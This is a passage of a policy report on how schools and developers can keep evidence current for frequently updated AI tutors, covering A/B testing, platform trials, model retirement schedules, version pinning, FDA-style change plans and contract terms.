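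Google is repeating trials of Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that asks pupils questions instead of giving solutions. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a gain of 0.258 SD in mathematics after eight weeks, in a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions. Google has published its trial methods for others to use and plans further trials in other countries. One of these, described in *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on science achievement* (Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman), tests the mode in physics and chemistry classes in India. In England, the research company Verian will compare Guided Learning with usual mathematics homework support in up to 51 schools in 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*.

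These trials will show whether Guided Learning helps in very different places, but not whether updates to Gemini have made it better or worse, because the country, subject, use and comparison group all change along with the model. If the English pupils gain 0.05 SD, the reason could be homework, the new model or the greater help already available to English pupils. To track updates, Google would have to repeat at least one trial with similar schools, the same kind of use and the same test.

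### IDinsight's cycle

IDinsight, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, recommends running fewer full trials and using A/B tests between them. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends that the developer first check that the model and the product work and that users' behaviour has begun to change. Once the design has settled, the developer runs a full trial against a group without the tutor, though how settled a product should be before its first trial is disputed. The developer then improves the tutor through A/B tests, using quick proxy outcomes where the final outcome takes too long to measure. It should choose these proxies before the full trial and record them during it, to check whether they change in line with pupils' scores.

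The developer adds each gain from an A/B test to the effect in the full trial to get a rough estimate for the current version:

T(n) ≈ T(0) + d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n),

where T(0) is the effect of the version in the full trial and each d is the gain from one update. IDinsight would run a new full trial when something important has changed in one of three areas. The circumstances may have changed, for instance because the tutor now serves a different population or schools have improved without it. The product may have grown, say from mathematics into science. Or users may behave differently, because the novelty has worn off or because they have learned to get good marks without learning the content.

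IDinsight admits that adding up gains relies on a strong assumption. The assumption would fail even if every A/B test measured learning directly. Suppose the full trial finds an effect of 0.10 SD, and the developer then tests 40 changes, about as many as Khan Academy tried in five months. Each change has a true effect of 0.01 SD, each test has a standard error of 0.02, and the developer adopts only the changes with a statistically significant gain at the one-sided 5 percent level. About five pass, largely by chance, so their measured gains average about 0.043 SD. Adding those gains to the trial result puts the current tutor's effect at 0.31 SD, when the true figure is 0.15.

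Gains from successive updates may also overlap. Two changes to Khanmigo each removed more than 80 percent of the answers it was giving away at the time, so the second had far fewer left to remove. If both changes helped pupils by making them think for themselves, the second probably added less to their learning than it would have alone.

The comparison group can change too, and no A/B test will reveal it. In an English trial of lesson planning, teachers with ChatGPT needed 69 percent of the planning time of a group who used no AI, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. In a later English trial, teachers with a tool called Aila needed 76 percent of the time of a group who were free to use other AI tools. Aila may save less time than ChatGPT, or the second comparison group may already have been saving some. In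 interviews for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 researchers who run trials of AI described the same difficulty. As AI spreads into everyday work, it becomes harder to say what "without AI" means and to find people who fit the description.

A developer can add up the gains from separate updates for a few months to decide what to work on next, but it shouldn't advertise the sum. Testing the newest version directly against the one from the full trial would give a single estimate that isn't inflated by choosing updates partly for their lucky results. It would still leave out any change in the comparison group.

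### Trials that add and drop versions

Medical researchers can use a platform trial to test new treatments without starting a new trial each time. Several treatments share one comparison group under a single plan, the master protocol, and treatments can join or leave according to rules written in advance. *Adaptive platform trials* (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) compares this to a football tournament in which every match takes place in the same stadium. Within months of the COVID-19 outbreak, one such trial showed that the drug dexamethasone helped patients hospitalized with the disease. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* extends the idea to AI models, with new versions joining the trial and old ones leaving.

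Suppose the developer of Fennel, the invented mathematics tutor, starts a rolling trial in autumn, assigning 400 pupils to exercises without a tutor, 400 to version 1 and 400 to version 2. With a good pre-test, the standard error of each version's estimated effect is about 0.05 SD. Under the protocol, the developer drops a version if the probability that its effect is at least 0.10 SD falls below 10 percent. *Educational platform trials simulator (EPTS)*, by Sayari, Singh and colleagues, uses a rule of this form, called a futility rule.

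At the end of the term, version 1 has an estimated effect of 0.02. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve around that estimate, the chance that the true effect reaches 0.10 is about 5 percent, so version 1 is dropped from the trial. Version 2, at 0.12, has a 66 percent chance and remains in the trial. In January the software collects new pre-test scores, reassigns the pupils and replaces version 1 with version 3. Testing the first two versions took 1,200 pupils in autumn because they shared a comparison group. Two separate trials would have needed 1,600.

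Ferreyro and colleagues warn against comparing a treatment added partway through a trial with people who joined before it. Version 3 started in January, so the developer should compare it only with pupils who worked without a tutor from January onwards. The autumn group studied in a different term and took a different test.

Schools have hardly used this design, and Sayari and colleagues found little written about it in education. They think too much adaptation within a school year, the length of most education trials, could harm pupils' learning. Schools also have nearly the same pupils from September to July, while hospitals admit new patients every day. Fennel's pupils might use three versions in three terms. Randomly assigning them again each term would balance what they had used before, but the trial could not detect a benefit that takes two years to appear.

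Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, would let a medical AI system keep learning from new data and from its users during the trial, under constant monitoring. Such a trial estimates the effect of the system together with its updates, but gives no separate result for any one version. This combined effect may be closer to what a school is buying when it subscribes to a tutor and receives every update, as long as the developer keeps updating the tutor in the same way.

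Reusing old results could make repeat trials cheaper. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes keeping an earlier trial's data on patients for whom the new model would have led to comparable decisions, and recruiting new patients only where the models disagree. This could work for a tutor that chooses exercises. If the new version would have given a pupil the same exercises all term, that pupil's result still applies. The method is much less promising for conversation, where one different reply can change everything the pupil types afterwards.

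### How evidence ages

A buyer with an old trial and several updates since then doesn't have to choose between trusting the trial and ignoring it. It can keep the estimate and widen the uncertainty. Let s be the standard error of the old result, k the number of updates since, and u the typical size of the change that one update makes to the effect. If updates are independent, and as likely to help as to harm, then

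aged standard error = √(s² + k·u²).

Suppose the old trial found an effect of 0.15 SD with a standard error of 0.05, and the tutor has since had four updates that could each shift the effect by about 0.05. The best estimate is still 0.15, but its standard error rises to √(0.0025 + 4 × 0.0025), or 0.11. The 95% interval, which ran from 0.05 to 0.25, widens to between −0.07 and 0.37, so the old trial no longer rules out that the current version has no effect.

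The developer then runs a small trial of the current version and finds 0.05 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. To combine the two results, the buyer weights each by one divided by its squared standard error. The old trial gets a weight of 80 and the new one 100:

(80 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.05) / 180 ≈ 0.09, with a standard error of 1/√180 ≈ 0.07.

Without the allowance for ageing, the old trial would have had four times the weight of the new one, and the combined estimate would have been 0.13 with a standard error of 0.04. The answer depends a good deal on u:

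| Typical shift per update (SD) | Old trial's standard error after four updates | Combined estimate (SD) | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Nobody has a good estimate of u for AI tutors. In *StudentBench*, swapping the language model made no detectable difference to what adults learned in an hour, which suggests u is small when only the model changes. In the Turkish trial, two sets of instructions for the same model produced exam results about 0.2 SD apart, so u should be larger when the instructions are rewritten. A developer that repeated the same trial on several versions could estimate u from the spread of the results, after subtracting the spread expected from chance alone.

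Even a rough value of u helps with planning. If u is 0.05, an old trial with a standard error of 0.05 is only as informative after three updates as a new one with a standard error of 0.10. With a good pre-test, the old trial takes about 800 pupils and the new one about 200. So a developer that updates every month gets little lasting value from a very large trial of a single version.

The formula assumes that both trials measured the same thing. Combining Medly's four-week result with a year-long result on a standardized test would produce a number with no clear meaning. The assumption that updates are as likely to harm as to help is also too pessimistic if a developer has been steadily improving its tutor, though the developer would need evidence from pupils to show that it has.

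### Objections to many small trials

Short trials can miss slow effects. The effect of Eedi's platform for lessons and homework became clearly significant only at 18 months, so a series of four-week trials might have led Eedi to abandon it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the same teachers from one round to the next, which would show whether results improve as they gain experience. A delayed test can help detect gains that fade. Two of the trials that the Education Endowment Foundation is funding for 2027 include a delayed test. The first gives it one to two weeks after a revision session, and the second gives it about three weeks after the lesson. Neither method replaces a trial that lasts a year or more, and Harrison and colleagues don't suggest that it does.

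Losing pupils is a more immediate threat to the Medly result. In the Medly group, 72 percent of pupils took the final test, compared with 67 percent in the comparison group. Suppose the extra pupils, about 25 of the 332 tested in the Medly group, were its highest scorers and would have skipped the test without Medly. If scores follow a bell curve, removing them lowers the group's average by roughly 0.15 SD and leaves an effect of about 0.18. The uneven loss therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although the interval around 0.18 comes close to zero, and the calculation assumes that Medly didn't cause any pupil to miss the test. Teachers could avoid most of the problem by holding the final test in a normal lesson, with a second date for absent pupils.

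Developers pay for many of these trials, as Medly did, and they want good results. The WhatWorked platform limits the influence of sponsors and teachers by assigning the pupils and running the standard analysis, but it doesn't control the marking. In Medly's trial, the pupils' own teachers approved the marks, and Harrison and colleagues would prefer independent markers who don't know which group a pupil was in. Teachers can also affect the result by how they run the lessons. In Eedi's one-year trial, the same teachers taught classes with and without the platform, and Eedi reports that some of the more reluctant ones put little effort into using it. Repeating a trial independently is the best protection against a sponsor's influence, and the English trial of Guided Learning will do this for Google's result from Sierra Leone.

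A long series of small trials also makes selective reporting easy. If a tutor had no effect, about one class trial in 40 would still show a significant gain. Those gains would average nearly 0.7 SD, because small trials need a large gain to reach significance, and a company could report only those trials. Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. Someone who recalculates the running average after each of ten equal trials, and announces success as soon as it is significant at the usual 5 percent level, has about a 19 percent chance of announcing success for a tutor with no effect. A stricter level of about 1 percent at each check brings the overall chance back to 5 percent.

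The platform could solve much of the first problem, since it records every trial when it assigns the pupils. It could publish the full list, including trials that teachers abandoned. Eedi set a good example when it chose to publish its one-year result, which wasn't significant. Common rules would help buyers check the trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines on transparency, repeatability and verification, and argues that trials of AI still lack the shared standards needed to compare their results. Results are arriving faster. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with causal evidence on generative AI in education in November, up from 20 in March.

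Finally, repeated trials take up school time. Testing probably took each Medly pupil about an hour, so a school that joined a new trial every half term would give up about six hours a year per pupil. Higgins found that teachers in the pilot were short of time, and that some schools were uneasy about teaching pupils in different ways when they normally adopt a practice together. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes sharing the work through a permanent network of volunteer districts, which would run quick randomized trials of new tools every term so that other districts could use the results without running their own. Volunteer districts are probably more enthusiastic about technology than most, so their trials may find larger effects than an ordinary district should expect. The network could check this by paying a few reluctant districts to take part each year.

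## Fixing versions and deciding which updates need new evidence

A trial result describes the tutor on sale only if the developer has not changed it since the trial. One response is version pinning, where the developer keeps a school on one named configuration for a stated period. Another is to let the tutor change and require new evidence when a change is big enough to matter. Schools will usually need both, because no developer can pin every part of a tutor, and suppliers now withdraw some models within weeks of releasing them.

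### What a developer can and can't hold still

A developer controls its own instructions, exercises, problem-checking tools and filters if it keeps them on its own systems. Some developers had stored their instructions with OpenAI as reusable prompts. In June 2026 OpenAI told them to move the text into their own code before the service closed on 30 November. It set the same closing date for the platform where developers ran stored test cases. A developer that missed the deadline could have lost the exact wording of an old version and the means of checking a new one.

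A developer can pin a model by requesting its dated name, but only until the supplier retires that model. The settings around the model are less stable. For example, a developer might get consistent replies by setting a low temperature, which reduces how much the model varies its choice of words. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed this setting from its interface in October 2026, and Google marked it as deprecated in July.

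A developer shouldn't pin every part of a tutor. If pupils find a phrase that gets harmful advice past the filter, the developer has to fix the filter that day, even if it has promised stable versions. OpenAI makes the same exception to its notice periods. The developer can limit how much the fix weakens its existing evidence by changing only the filter, recording the change and rerunning the stored cases afterwards.

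Pinning also has no effect on how people use the tutor. Teachers in Medly's trial used the same software in lessons or as homework, and pupils using Khanmigo found new ways to get answers out of it. Evidence about a pinned tutor therefore still goes out of date, though probably more slowly.

### Notice periods and the school year

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises 60 days, down from a general promise of six months in 2025. It also sets a tentative date for each current model, about a year after release, and does not plan to retire the model before then. Google's record is harder to plan around. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave its main stable models at least a year from release, but some of its 2026 models lasted about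 two months.

| Model | Released | Notice | Withdrawn | Length of notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | They fail |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | They fail |
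| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 4 weeks | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers them |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None in Google's log | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers them |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 2 weeks | Gemini 4 Carbon answers them |

The two most recent Gemini notices in the table come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Developers had little reason to expect some of these withdrawals. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash with an introductory price that ran until 31 December, then replaced the model in October. On 18 September it said its 2.5 models were not deprecated, but about six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw two of them.

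The last column matters most for evidence. When OpenAI or Anthropic withdraws a model, a tutor that still requests it stops working, and somebody notices. When Google withdraws one, it sends the request to a newer model, so the tutor may keep replying while the developer's records still show the old name. A dated or numbered name therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed model.

This has already affected a tested tutor. Asher and colleagues published their trial of a tutor running on Gemini 3.5 Flash in November 2026, but since 8 October Google's main developer interface has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Developers still requesting 3.5 Flash therefore got the update without choosing it. In *StudentBench*'s results, Gemini 3.6 Flash fails a non-inferiority test against 3.5 Flash, although the difference could be due to chance.

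A school year lasts about ten months, but in September a developer using an OpenAI model can count on it only until about March. A developer using Claude can rely on the tentative retirement dates, which were 5 February 2027 for Opus 4.6, 28 May 2027 for Opus 4.8 and 24 July 2027 for Opus 5. To be fairly sure of keeping one model until the end of June, the developer would have to choose one released that same summer, when hardly anyone had tested it with pupils.

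Trials have the same problem. A four-week trial like Medly's fits inside most of these notice periods, and a twelve-week one fits inside OpenAI's standard period but not Anthropic's. None of the periods covers the 11 months planned for the average registered trial of AI, or the two school years of the Khanmigo trial. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies.

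A developer may be able to keep a model longer by buying it from a different company. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, for example, and Google's cloud service announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that lets a customer keep using a model after its shutdown date. A developer can avoid retirements by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but it has to pay for the machines and may have to accept a weaker model.

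Notice that a model will be withdrawn from a consumer product can be much shorter. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. A school whose pupils use ChatGPT's study mode has no contract with a developer that could delay such a change.

### What pinning costs and what updating costs

Keeping a tutor on one version means earlier evidence still applies, but it also preserves the tutor's faults. If Khan Academy had kept GPT-4o for Khanmigo's main reply so that an old result still applied, the tutor would have continued giving away answers about 30 times as often as it did after the switch to GPT-4.1. If the version isn't fixed, the tutor may improve or get worse without the school knowing.

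A rough calculation shows when each policy is better. Suppose a trial found an effect of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.05, and the developer plans four updates over the next year. Each update adds 0.01 SD on average, with a typical deviation of 0.05 SD from that average if nobody tests the updates with pupils. Suppose testing cuts that deviation to 0.02 SD by catching most of the bad updates.

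| Policy for the year | Expected effect (SD) | Standard error (SD) | Chance that the true effect is zero or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the tested version | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Take four untested updates | 0.14 | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| Take four tested updates | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.4% |

Untested updates give a higher expected effect than pinning, but a much higher risk that the tutor achieves nothing. To bring that risk down to the pinned tutor's 2.3 percent, each update would have to add about 0.03 SD on average, so four updates would add more than Khanmigo's yearly gain. Tested updates do better than pinning on both measures. These deviations are guesses, but the ranking doesn't depend much on them as long as testing catches the bad updates. Pinning is therefore mainly useful during a trial or for developers that can't test properly. It makes little sense for a tutor without a good trial,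 because there is no result to protect.

Pinning a version for a long time also means that many changes arrive at once. A developer that stays on GPT-4.1 until January 2027 and then accepts OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, skips about 17 months of releases in one step and must do so by a deadline. In a November 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it has "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. The replacement for GPT-5 was GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and GPT-6.1 Sol by November, so a developer that tested early may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended.

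Developers also have to maintain every version they pin. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. A tutoring company with 50 districts on 50 versions would have a similar problem, because it would have to test each safety fix 50 times. It would be cheaper to give all districts the same calendar, with one large release in the summer, perhaps a smaller one at midyear, and only safety fixes in between.

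### Sorting updates by what they change

Harrison and colleagues distinguish between the technology (the model and interface), the instructional features (such as diagnostic feedback) and the teaching purpose. An evaluator can use these categories to sort updates. The sorting of particular updates in the table and the tests listed for them are this report's own. The choice of tests is a judgement based on the trials and experiments in earlier sections.

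| Update | What it changes | Evidence that carries over | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix, such as a clearer button or a corrected exercise | Technology | Everything | Stored cases that involve the changed text |
| Newer model from the same family | Technology, and sometimes how the tutor helps | The trial result, with a wider margin of error | All stored cases on both versions, then a non-inferiority test with pupils |
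| Model from another supplier | Technology, and probably how the tutor helps | The case for the teaching method; the trial only as a starting estimate | As above, plus experts' labels on a sample of replies and a short delayed test without the tutor |
| New way to reach the tutor, such as opening by itself | Technology, but also how often pupils use it | Evidence on the quality of replies | The share of pupils who use it, by randomly assigned class |
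| New rule on giving help, such as full solutions on request | Instructional feature | Evidence on the exercises and on safety | A new trial against pupils without the tutor, ending in a closed-book test |
| New subject or age group | Content and pupils; the purpose may stay the same | The teaching method, as a rationale only | New stored cases, including safety and reading level, and a new trial with those pupils |

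The third row requires experts because the scoring model that checks replies may miss faults typical of an unfamiliar supplier's models. The last row is strict even for neighbouring topics. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates why with an invented legal-research assistant. Lawyers review its memos, and 1 in 200 is defective when the question is about termination clauses, compared with 18 in 200 when it is about notice periods. Both topics belong to employment law, but good results on one are weak evidence about the other. Someone buying a mathematics tutor might think fractions and ratios are just as closely related.

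Reynolds's main point is that separate findings, each sound, don't automatically combine into a sound conclusion. So evidence about one build doesn't extend to a later one just because the product has kept its name. To decide whether it does extend, an evaluator should compare the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period in the old study with those in the new use. Each mismatch needs its own evidence. For a tutor, a change of model is a mismatch in the system, and a new age group is a mismatch in the cases. Using the tutor for homework after a trial in supervised lessons is a mismatch in conditions, even if the software is identical. Reynolds suggests that buyers either freeze the components or retest after a trigger declared in advance.

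The table's weakness is that developers classify an update by what they edited, which may differ from what pupils experience. Khan Academy's move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 looked like a change of model within one family, but it nearly stopped the tutor from giving away answers, which is what a new rule on help would aim to do. That change was an improvement, but another might not be. The classification should therefore depend on the tutor's behaviour. The developer starts with the row that matches its edit, runs the stored cases, and moves the update to the row for a new rule on help if the amount of help the tutor gives has risen or fallen by more than a limit set beforehand.

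That limit should apply to individual cases as well as the average. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. The median shift in a model's average score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven. An update could similarly leave a tutor's average almost unchanged while helping pupils who are nearly right and confusing those who are lost.

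Because small changes add up, the developer should compare each new version with the version tested in the last trial, not only with the previous one. If the trial version is no longer available, the developer can use its saved replies to the stored cases.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have already had to decide which software updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that helps doctors read scans, and the maker must normally submit it again after any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the maker include a predetermined change control plan in its first application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new submission. The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August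 2025). These plans are optional, and Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorized some in all three of its approval routes.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and states whether people or the software itself will make them. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model and measure its performance against pass marks set beforehand, and how users will hear about the update. In the impact assessment, the maker compares the unchanged device with a version that has each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

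In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time. Its plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions it highlights) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves alone) stay above a set level. The maker retrains the model, finds it 20 percent faster and statistically equivalent to the original, and releases it after recording the change. Later the maker wants to use a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover doses, and the change could affect safety, so the maker needs a new submission.

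Makers can't use the plans to move a device outside its intended use, and changing a plan generally requires a new submission. The rules also guard against slow decline when a maker seeks approval by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the maker must compare its own device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous edition, adds that an updated version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it separately.

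Much of this would suit schools. Fennel's developer could file a plan with a district each summer. The plan would allow corrected wording, new exercises on topics from the trial, and a successor model from the same family. It would also specify the stored cases used to test each change and the margin each change must meet. Showing worked solutions on request wouldn't be on the list, so the developer would have had to run a new trial before making that change. The district would know in August how the tutor might change by June.

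The comparison fails in several places, most importantly in measurement. A maker can run new detection software on stored images in which doctors have already marked the lesions, and the result is close to what patients will experience. No set of stored conversations shows how much pupils will learn from a tutor, so a tutor's pass mark has to be based on quick measures or on a comparison among pupils that takes weeks. An equivalence result that is enough evidence for an imaging system would be only part of the evidence needed for a tutor.

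Device makers also usually know what they are going to change, whereas a tutoring company often rents its model from a supplier. It can't describe a model the supplier hasn't released, and it may get two weeks' notice or none. Its plan would have to cover a type of change, such as "the next model in this family", which is vaguer than the FDA recommends. The number of changes is also a problem, because the FDA wants a short list and Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in five months.

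The FDA and school districts differ most in enforcement. If a device maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized. A district has only a contract. Few districts have staff who could judge whether a plan's tests are adequate, but several could share a reviewer or ask a certifier to approve plans as well as products.

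### Terms to put in the contract

A school can get much of the benefit of a change plan through its contract with the developer.

| Term | What the developer agrees to do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Version log | Record the date of each change, the part changed, the old and new model, the reason and the test results | A supplier may change its model without telling the developer |
| Notice | Announce planned changes in advance, and pass on a supplier's retirement notice within days | The supplier's own notice, which may be two weeks |
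| Rollback | Return the school to the previous version on request, within a stated time | The old model must still be available |
| Frozen copy for evaluators | Keep the instructions, tools, exercises, filters and settings of any version in a trial, with its replies to the stored cases | The developer usually can't keep the model itself |
| Safety exception | Fix urgent faults at once, then log the fix and rerun the stored cases | None, if the developer keeps it to real emergencies |

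Schools should take particular care over notice of model retirements, because suppliers notify developers rather than schools. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own service, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. A developer who doesn't check can miss a retirement, and its schools would then find out when the tutor fails. Schools should also ask which model is actually behind each name, since Google may be answering requests for an old model with a new one.

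Rollback protects a school for a few weeks or months after an update, when teachers are most likely to notice a fault. A developer could keep the previous version running for half a term after each large release. It can't promise this when the release is forced by the retirement of the old model, so those releases should be tested the longest beforehand.

The contract term that evaluators need most is a frozen copy of the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again, but for now researchers can't repeat a trial on a retired model. The next best thing is a record of the old version's replies, which the developer can make before a shutdown by running every stored case several times. In October 2026 a user on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from a retired version of GPT-3.5, which would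 have been easy to save while the model was still running. Reynolds recommends keeping the reply and score for each question, the prompts, the model build and the scorers' decisions, because later evaluators can't recover them from an average. Where pupils' messages are too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could have controlled access.

Some of these terms already appear in public rules. Under England's product safety standards, developers should test new versions before release and tell users if a product's uses have changed. A school could copy both expectations into a contract. The FDA recommends more disclosure, with device makers describing each change to users, reporting the device's current performance, and announcing updates through means such as a version history. It also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks. A district could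 ask an AI tutor's developer to post the same kind of summary on its website, where teachers and parents could read it.

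## Setting the requirement for a particular deployment

A good contract limits the harm a bad update can do, but a district must first decide how much evidence to require before pupils use a tutor. ESSA's tiers don't settle this, because they are based on studies of a product and don't account for what it will replace. People who work on the question hold four main positions: wait for a positive trial, build evidence in stages, randomize early and often, or use the tutor now and monitor it.

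### Waiting for a positive trial

Technology that seems likely to work often fails in ordinary schools. J-PAL is a network of researchers who run randomized trials of social programmes, and its *AI for social good* cites classroom laptops, which often fell short of their great promise. Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether a product works, as both the American federal study and the Turkish trial showed. Once every school has a product, it is harder to cancel, and no schools are left without it for comparison.

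The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo piloted Letrus, software that gives students feedback on their essays, alongside a randomized trial, and waited for the results before extending it to all its schools. Students with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests, as Abrol, Chia and colleagues describe in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*.

If only a trial of the current version counts as evidence, a frequently updated tutor will never reach schools. Anyone who wants a trial before deployment therefore has to accept a trial of an earlier version, along with checks on the updates made since.

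### Building evidence in stages

In the Brookings commentary *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, Alicea and McCormick (2026) recommend starting with small, quick tests of whether a tool is workable and which design choices help, then testing whether it changes the behaviour it is meant to change. They would run a large randomized trial only when the product is stable, schools use it consistently and early results suggest that outcomes are improving. An earlier trial may find no effect because few pupils used the tool properly, and the developer will have spent its money without learning what to fix. Alicea and McCormick insist that this sequence doesn't lower standards, because the trial is still required.

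The early stages can be short. Leanlab Education, an American nonprofit, tests products in schools. According to *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education (DfE), Leanlab's usability studies take three to four weeks, its feasibility studies four to eight, and its rounds of testing and revision eight to twelve. A tutor that went straight from one stage to the next would finish all three in 15 to 24 weeks.

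The most detailed staged scheme has four levels. The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that build AI tools, started it, and the Center for Global Development and J-PAL helped develop it. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to match their requirements to the product's stage and not to demand an impact trial too soon. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds a minimum for each level. The last column of the table applies each minimum to a mathematics tutor.

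| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation | For a mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three scoring criteria with pass marks, a safety measure, 30 to 50 stored cases and expert review | Wrong answers, leaked solutions, unsafe replies |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic logs, rates of first and repeated use, an A/B test of improvements | How often pupils turn to the tutor after a mistake |
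| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel or do? | One outcome that matters for the decision, one early warning of harm, and a check outside the product | A short test without the tutor |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve the final outcome? | A comparison group, enough people, a frozen version or a few recorded ones, and cost data | A school test, with some pupils going without the tutor |

The minimums at the lower levels are easy to pass. A tutor with no failures in 50 cases could still fail on up to 6 percent of similar ones, and a tutor with no failures in 30 cases could fail on up to nearly 10 percent. Khanmigo would have done very well on first use, although the typical pupil seldom turned to it after a mistake. The outside check at level 3 matters most, because plain GPT-4 would have passed level 2 and improved practice scores, and the harm showed up only on an exam taken without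 it.

Any staged scheme that waits until a tutor is "stable" before requiring a trial has a weakness, because a developer that changes its tutor as often as Khan Academy does can always argue that its product isn't ready. The cycle of trials and A/B tests that IDinsight recommends has the same weakness. Alicea and McCormick acknowledge that many organisations grow large without basic data on outcomes. A district or ministry could prevent this by tying the trial to the number of users, for instance by requiring one before a tutor passes 10,000 pupils, whatever stage its developer thinks it has reached.

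### Randomizing early and often

Others would run randomized trials from the start. This is easiest while few pupils have the tutor, because as AI spreads, pupils in the comparison group start using AI tools of their own. J-PAL researchers writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review call for independent evaluations during adoption and for researchers to draw lessons across many of them. Schools can also use an early trial to identify and stop a harmful tutor while it is still in only a few classrooms.

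To make such trials more useful, CGD proposes that researchers publish mid-trial and final results in a registry without waiting for the paper, and register pilots that failed before becoming trials. It also proposes that each trial include a third group, which would get the version schools could realistically afford, with a cheaper model or less supervision. This group is valuable for testing tutors because the version in a trial often comes with attention that an ordinary school won't get.

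CGD also suggests that the skill of the team building an AI tool may matter more than the tool itself. If so, a good result for one tutor is better evidence about the same developer's next version than about a rival's tutor built on the same model.

The drawback of starting trials early is that teachers and pupils have had the least practice with the product, as happened with Eedi's platform. Early results should therefore determine whether testing continues, and only strong evidence of harm should rule a product out.

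### Using the tutor now and monitoring it

Waiting also harms some pupils. In England in 2024–25, 25.6 percent of disadvantaged pupils achieved a strong pass in English and mathematics at 16, compared with 52.8 percent of other pupils. A 14-year-old who waits two years for a trial will have sat those exams before the results arrive. If the school offers no tutor in the meantime, many pupils will use an ordinary chatbot that gives them answers, which is the arrangement that did harm in Turkey.

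The full title of *Insights from early adopters of artificial intelligence in schools*, a study of English schools and colleges, begins "The biggest risk is doing nothing", though the study calls the use of AI in education largely experimental. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* presents a more careful version of this idea, treating evaluation as a continuing cycle of deployment, adaptation and improvement that still includes impact evaluation.

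Monitoring can catch unsafe replies, outages and pupils who stop logging in, but it can't catch a tutor that teaches little, because it doesn't show how the same pupils would have done without it. A district that relies on monitoring therefore needs at least a comparison group, which it can create by randomizing the order of adoption.

### What the requirement should depend on

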